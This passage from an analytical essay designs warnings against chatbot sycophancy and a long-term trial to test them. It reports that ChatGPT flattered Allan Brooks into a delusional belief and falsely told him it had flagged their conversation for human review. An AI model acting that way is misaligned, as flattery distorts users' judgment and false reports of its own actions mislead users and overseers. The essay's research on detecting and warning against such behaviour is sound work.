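A warning on every flagged reply would give this user 90 false warnings a month. The alternative is to warn when the detector has flagged k of the last n replies. A new warning then appears when the latest reply gets a flag, the reply that has just dropped out of the count had none, and exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 replies in between had one. If p is the chance that any reply gets a flag, the chance of a new warning at each reply is:

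C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k + 1)

C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 replies from n − 1. For five flags in ten replies and p = 0.1, the result is 0.00067, or about 0.6 false warnings in 900 replies.

The table compares four rules. The delay is the median number of replies between the start of a loop and the warning, assuming no recent flags. The last column uses Chandra and colleagues' simulation to show how certain a naive user who started out undecided would be of the false belief by the time of the warning, if every reply had supported it.

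| Rule | False warnings per month | Delay in replies | Simulated user's certainty in the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged reply | 90 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 of the last 10 | 14 | 4 | 84% |
| 5 of the last 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 92% |
| 7 of the last 10 | 0.005 (one in 17 years) | 9 | 97% |

Waiting for five flags instead of one removes more than 99% of the false warnings and delays the warning by about five replies. That delay seems well worth accepting in a loop that lasts weeks, but less so if people become convinced as fast as the simulated user, who is already 92% sure when the warning arrives.

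A company can also justify stronger action when more replies are flagged. A reply has a 75% chance of being flagged in a loop and a 10% chance outside one. If one reply in 1,000 belongs to a loop, a single flag raises the probability of a loop to only 0.7%. If one stretch of ten replies in 1,000 belongs to a loop, exactly five flags raise that probability to about 4%, and exactly seven raise it to 97%. On these numbers, seven flags would justify blocking the conversation, but five would justify only a modest notice.

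All of this assumes, probably wrongly, that one flag doesn't make the next more likely. Someone planning a wedding may get warm, enthusiastic replies all afternoon, and a detector that mistakes one of them for flattery will probably mistake the others too.

If the detector wrongly flagged 55% of harmless replies on one day in ten and 5% on the other days, the average would still be 10%. But the five-flag rule would produce about five false warnings a month, and the seven-flag rule about four, up from one in 17 years. Missed replies may cluster too, since a detector that doesn't recognize one kind of flattery could miss an entire loop. A company would therefore have to count false warnings in real conversations instead of calculating them from the error rate for single replies.

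Researchers have tested related methods on other kinds of conversation. *AERIC* (2026) monitors harmful dialogue with a moving average that gives recent text more weight, and sets the threshold so that at most 10% of safe examples trigger it. *PreScam* (2026) measures how early a detector raises the alarm, in turns before the scam's final phase, with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%. Fixing the rate allows a fair comparison of detectors, but false alarms on 10% of turns would be far too many for a chatbot that someone uses every day.

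### The transcripts of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, whose spiral Chandra and colleagues mention, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

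OpenAI developed these classifiers with the MIT Media Lab and released them in March 2025. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

Adler ran the classifiers retrospectively, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was using any on live conversations at the time. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If so, the system had no response beyond silent logging.

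At a flag rate of 85%, the five-flag rule would have triggered a warning within ten replies more than 99% of the time, if replies were independent. Even a warning after a hundred replies would have left most of the three weeks to intervene. But the sample comes from one extreme case, and Adler's figures don't show how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. If the classifiers flag half of all chats for unwavering agreement, a threshold that triggers a warning for Brooks would also interrupt millions of other people.

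The case also shows how the highest level of escalation can fail. When Brooks realized that he had been misled and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it replied that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm and received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. According to the New York Times, as cited by Nolan, another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free. A blocking warning that offered an independent second opinion might have the same effect earlier.

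### Break reminders in current products

Companies have done more to address session length than sycophancy. ChatGPT, for example, reminds users to take breaks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the chatbot's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so besides giving users a rest, a break might help them avoid this problem if they return to a new chat. Adler recommends nudging users towards new chats for this reason.

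According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), teenagers now get these reminders more often, though it doesn't give the interval. Anthropic's reminders are optional. Its *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users choose how much daily use of Claude triggers a reminder, which they can snooze or dismiss. They can also set quiet hours, during which Claude asks them to confirm that they want to continue.

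Neither company appears to have published data on whether people stop when they see these reminders, or still do after months. Anthropic may not have had the data. Its head of wellbeing policy told Engadget that the company had no system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the dashboard that includes the reminders (*How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*).

Claude has also told users to rest without any such setting. Fortune (2026) reports that some people found this thoughtful and others annoying. One user complained that Claude often did it at about 8:30 in the morning. A badly timed reminder like this gives people a reason to ignore the same advice late at night.

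Warning users at fixed intervals, as some laws require, is easy to implement and needs no detector. But someone who spends three hours on a tax return gets the same warnings as someone the chatbot flatters for three hours. Session length would be more useful as one piece of evidence among several. If, in sessions longer than two hours, one stretch of replies in 100 belonged to a loop instead of one in 1,000, five flags out of ten would mean a 28% probability of a loop instead of 4%. The company could then warn earlier in long sessions without warning everyone else more often.

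### Warnings that come too late or do harm

Any rule that waits for a pattern will miss some emergencies, so the ladder lets a single message lead directly to human review, such as when a person writes that they are about to hurt someone. Dr Whiteside, a clinician interviewed by Psychiatric Times (2025), argues that a chatbot should first judge urgency and then direct people more firmly towards human help the more distressed they are. She also wants the chatbot to repeat every time that it is a machine, but people may stop noticing this reminder.

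Fast spirals without an obvious emergency are harder to catch. If a chatbot persuades someone within five replies to send an angry resignation letter, the five-flag rule will probably miss it. Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring back the false warnings. Designers could instead lower it only when the user mentions an action that is hard to undo, such as quitting a job, stopping medication or transferring money.

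Interruptions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Someone who has just described a painful breakup may take a sycophancy warning to mean that they don't deserve sympathy. The risk is greater for people who are losing touch with reality. Three of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants felt that they were being watched. A notice that the company had detected a pattern in their conversation would be partly true, and they could take it as proof that they were being watched. Nobody seems to have tested how people in this state react to sycophancy warnings.

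A warning could reduce this risk by describing the chatbot ("This chatbot has agreed with you in most of its recent replies") instead of diagnosing the user ("your conversation shows signs of a delusional spiral"). For someone in serious distress, a change in the chatbot's replies or contact from a person they trust may be safer than any label. But an ordinary user flagged by mistake would probably find a call from a worried relative much more upsetting than a label.

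Companies also have commercial reasons to set thresholds high. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue. It recounts that OpenAI replaced its earlier model with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, then partially restored the old one within 24 hours because of complaints. OpenAI says it doesn't try to hold people's attention. Even so, a warning that interrupts praise is likely to annoy some paying customers, while users who don't get a warning may never know they should have.

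Even a company that cared only about its users would want to avoid false alarms, so a high threshold isn't proof of bad faith. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged the opposite error, writing that some content had escaped blocking because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. To judge whether a threshold is reasonable, outsiders would need to know, besides the number of warnings, how many loops the system missed and how long it took to catch the others.

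## How a trial lasting months could settle the question

The longest trial of sycophancy warnings so far seems to have lasted two weeks. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded its findings without showing them. In the second, it put a small coloured label under each reply, which users could click for an explanation.

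People noticed the labels, and 42 of the 45 said afterwards that they remembered a particular one or the conversation it appeared in. But their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. They challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for sources after 10.8% of visible flags, compared with 8.7% of hidden ones the week before, but the difference was not statistically significant across participants.

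With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Everyone saw the labels in the same week, so a difference between the weeks could also come from what people were working on. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the labels, which gave them a reason to look at them that ordinary users don't have.

A trial that could show whether a warning loses its effect over time would have to run for months, with far more people and a group that sees no warnings. It would also have to measure more than attention.

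### Four things to measure

The first outcome is whether users still notice the warning banner. Eye trackers can measure this in a small subgroup. Everyone else could try to pick out the banner's wording from several plausible versions, which is a stricter test than asking whether they remember it. Taking this test reminds people that the banner exists, so each participant should take it only once, in a randomly chosen month.

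Trust in the chatbot is the next measure. It is easy to ask users about, but the one-session label experiments showed that it can fall while their judgment stays the same.

The third outcome is how much participants' beliefs change. Every few weeks, participants would describe a real dilemma, rate how right they had been, discuss it with the chatbot and then rate themselves again.

The last and most important questions are about behavior outside the chat, such as whether the participant apologized, asked a friend for an opinion or sent an angry message. People may misreport this, so researchers could ask some participants to name a partner or friend willing to answer the same questions.

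A trial of cigarette warnings shows that measuring only the earlier outcomes, such as thoughts of quitting, can make warnings look successful even when there is no detectable difference in smoking. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, randomly gave 357 smokers ordinary US packs, blank packs or packs with graphic pictures for three months. Smokers with the graphic packs came to enjoy their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting than those with ordinary packs. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in how much they smoked, according to both their own reports and saliva tests for a breakdown product of nicotine.

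### A three-week experiment to build on

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Lujain Ibrahim, who co-led the experiment with sycophancy banners, also led this research. The fourth study is the best model for a longer trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long, for three weeks. They discussed topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

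By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they did not spend less time with other people. They were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. That shift towards the chatbot appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so at least this effect of flattery did not wear off quickly.

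The study tested sycophancy, not warnings, and it leaves open whether warnings could make users prefer a less flattering chatbot. But a trial of warnings should copy its neutral chatbot and give it to one group without a warning. Comparison with that group would show whether flattery distorts the judgment being measured. If it doesn't, no warning can reduce the distortion, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the warning failed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did.

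### Why one group should see the warning late

The main comparison could have five groups, all using the same chatbot for six months after a few weeks without any warnings:

- The first group never sees a warning.
- The second sees a static banner from the start.
- The third sees a polymorphic banner with the same message.
- The fourth sees a triggered warning that is nearly always correct.
- The fifth, the late group, first sees the static banner in month three.

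Researchers could make the triggered warning accurate without a good detector. They would instruct the chatbot to flatter users in some conversations and stay neutral in others, then show the warning only in the flattering ones. Every group would get the same mix of flattering and neutral conversations.

The late group helps to explain any decline in the static banner's benefit. Suppose that benefit, compared with no warning, falls from 0.15 standard deviations in the first week to 0.05 in month three. Users may have become used to the banner. But an update may also have made the chatbot less flattering, leaving the banner less to correct, or users may bring different problems to the chatbot in December than in September.

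Users may have tired of the flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated warm, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot about 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was about 4 points.

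The late group goes through the same updates, seasons and months of flattery as the second group, but the banner is new to it. If the banner's benefit in the late group's first week with it is 0.14, then 0.09 of the second group's loss comes from having seen the banner before. If the benefit is only 0.06, nearly all of the second group's loss has another cause.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend this kind of comparison for any tool that advises people repeatedly. They call the difference between long-exposed and newly exposed people on the same date the habituation effect. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

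This habituation effect is broader than psychological habituation because it includes people who still notice the advice but have decided it is useless. To distinguish them from people who no longer notice it, researchers could change the banner's appearance for the final week. If users had simply stopped noticing the banner, both attention and benefit should partly return. If they had decided the advice was useless, they might look again but would probably not change their behavior.

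Wang and Baiocchi also suggest taking the tool away from some participants. If users who lose the banner remain harder to sway than people who never had one, they have learned its message, and it may not matter that they had stopped looking at it.

Google has used similar comparisons to study "ads blindness", users' declining tendency to click on search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that seasons and system updates could hide the slow changes they were looking for, and that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models. Instead, they compared users who had seen a new version of the ads for weeks with a new group, chosen each day, who had mostly seen the old version. Choosing a new group each day would also suit a trial of warnings, because much of the loss of attention may happen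 within days, and a single group that starts late is new to the banner only briefly.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the static banner. "Benefit" means the difference in belief or behavior between the group that sees the banner and the group without a warning, measured on the same date.

| Explanation | Second group at the start | Second group in month three | Late group in its first week |
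|---|---|---|---|
| Users habituated to the banner | Clear benefit | Little benefit, and few notice the banner | Clear benefit |
| The banner never worked | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| The model, the season or the appeal of flattery changed | Clear benefit | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| Users learned the message | Clear benefit | Clear benefit, even if few notice the banner | Clear benefit |

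A warning banner might lower users' trust at first without ever reducing sycophancy's effects on them, and they might notice it less each month. Researchers who measured only attention would then report habituation, even though the banner had never helped users.

A warning can seem to lose its effect simply because some users quit the chatbot during the trial. Suppose half of 100 users heed the warning 80% of the time and the other half heed it 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. If the warning leads half of the more attentive group to quit, the average among the remaining 75 users falls to 40%, although nobody's response has weakened. The users who quit may also be the ones the warning helped most. If the users who quit were instead those who found the warning annoying and ignored it, the warning would seem to become more effective.

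If this were happening, researchers would see more departures among warned users than unwarned ones, and a decline that shrinks or disappears when they count everyone originally assigned to the group. They would therefore have to keep surveying people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this when it surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis included them with their use counted as zero.

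Researchers running a warning trial should also ask people who stop using the chatbot whether they switched to another, since the new one may flatter them just as much. In the last of the five studies led by Ibrahim, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### How many people the trial needs

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give formulas that reduce to:

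n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × k / d²

Here, n is the number of people in each group and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The factor k depends on how the analysis uses each person's earlier answers. If the analysis compares only the groups' final scores, k is 1, so detecting a difference of 0.15 takes 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 people per group.

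Detecting that the warning has lost half of this effect would take a much larger trial, because the difference to detect is only 0.075. Researchers would measure how much each person's score changed between the first month and the last, then compare the group that saw the warning with the group that didn't. Here k = 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's scores in those two months. If ρ is 0.5, k is again 1, and the trial needs 15.68 / 0.075², or about 2,800 people per group.

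A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, because Walters and colleagues found that average across 464 correlations from 20 health trials, though correlations tended to be lower when the measurements were further apart. If the correlation were 0.4, the trial would need about 3,350 people per group. The comparison between the late group and the second group needs fewer people, because it uses scores from a single date. If researchers adjust those scores for each person's score before the warnings began, k = 1 − ρ², and about 2,100 people per group are enough at a correlation of 0.5.

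A trial with five groups of 2,800 would need 14,000 people, and even that may be too few to test whether the static banner's effect fades. In the one-session experiment, the banner's estimated effect on users' belief that they were right was only 0.08. Detecting a drop to half that size would take about 9,800 people per group.

A sensible design would therefore start with a short trial of about 700 people per group and continue for months only with the warnings that work at first. The short trial would probably miss an effect of 0.08, but that is below Ibrahim and colleagues' threshold for a meaningful effect.

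These numbers include only people who finish the trial. In *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, 80% completed all five sessions when the sessions were a week apart, but 50% did when they were four weeks apart. Higher pay made no significant difference. If half the participants dropped out, the five groups would need 28,000 people at the start. Dropout can be lower, though. *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* reports that 254 of 331 people (77%) returned after about a year.

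Weekly surveys would keep more people in the trial, but would also make using the chatbot feel more like work. A difference in dropout between conditions would be worse than high dropout overall. In the three-week experiment, 15.7% of chatbot users dropped out, with no significant difference between conditions. Dropout may differ more in a trial of warnings, since people who saw the sycophancy banner said they were less likely to use the chatbot again.

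### When the chatbot changes

The three-week experiment used the same version of GPT-4o throughout. Researchers could also use the same model for six months if they chose an open-weight one, whose files they can keep, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. But an unchanged model may soon behave differently from the ones people use. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

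If the trial uses a commercial chatbot instead, researchers could ask it the same test questions every week to see when it becomes more or less flattering. If an update reaches all the groups on the same day, comparisons between the groups on any one date are still fair. But if the update makes the chatbot much less flattering halfway through the trial, researchers may no longer be able to tell whether any of the warnings still work.

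### Exposing people to flattery

Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives, so an ethics board would have good reason to hesitate before approving a six-month trial. Informed consent is also difficult, because telling participants that the chatbot flatters people is itself a sycophancy warning. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants only afterwards that the chatbot's support was part of the experiment rather than a real judgment of them. That may be adequate for a conversation of eight turns, but in a six-month trial someone might end a relationship on the chatbot's advice before being told.

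Adding warnings to the chatbots people already use, as Elangovan and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem, because the group without warnings would be no worse off than outside the trial. But the triggered warning would again depend on an imperfect detector. A research chatbot that flattered people no more than popular products do would be a reasonable compromise, provided the researchers excluded people at risk of psychosis or suicide, monitored conversations and agreed in advance when to stop the trial.

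### What companies could contribute

A large AI company would have enough users to detect small effects, and could find 9,800 people per group among a tiny fraction of them. It could also randomize the banner inside its normal product and see who returns, without paying anyone to take part.

However, usage figures alone could mislead the company. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some measures of quality from the system that ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, a company could drop a sycophancy warning because usage fell in the first month, even if the warning would have increased usage later. The company also couldn't tell from its logs whether a user apologized to their sister, so outside researchers would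 have to survey a random sample from each group.

Researchers can get some of this data without a company's help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 326 participants shared records of how long they had used ChatGPT and how many messages they had sent. Elangovan and colleagues' extension recorded whole conversations, but only 45 of the 134 people who qualified for their study installed it correctly and completed both weeks. People willing to let researchers read their chats for six months may also be unusually interested in the warnings.
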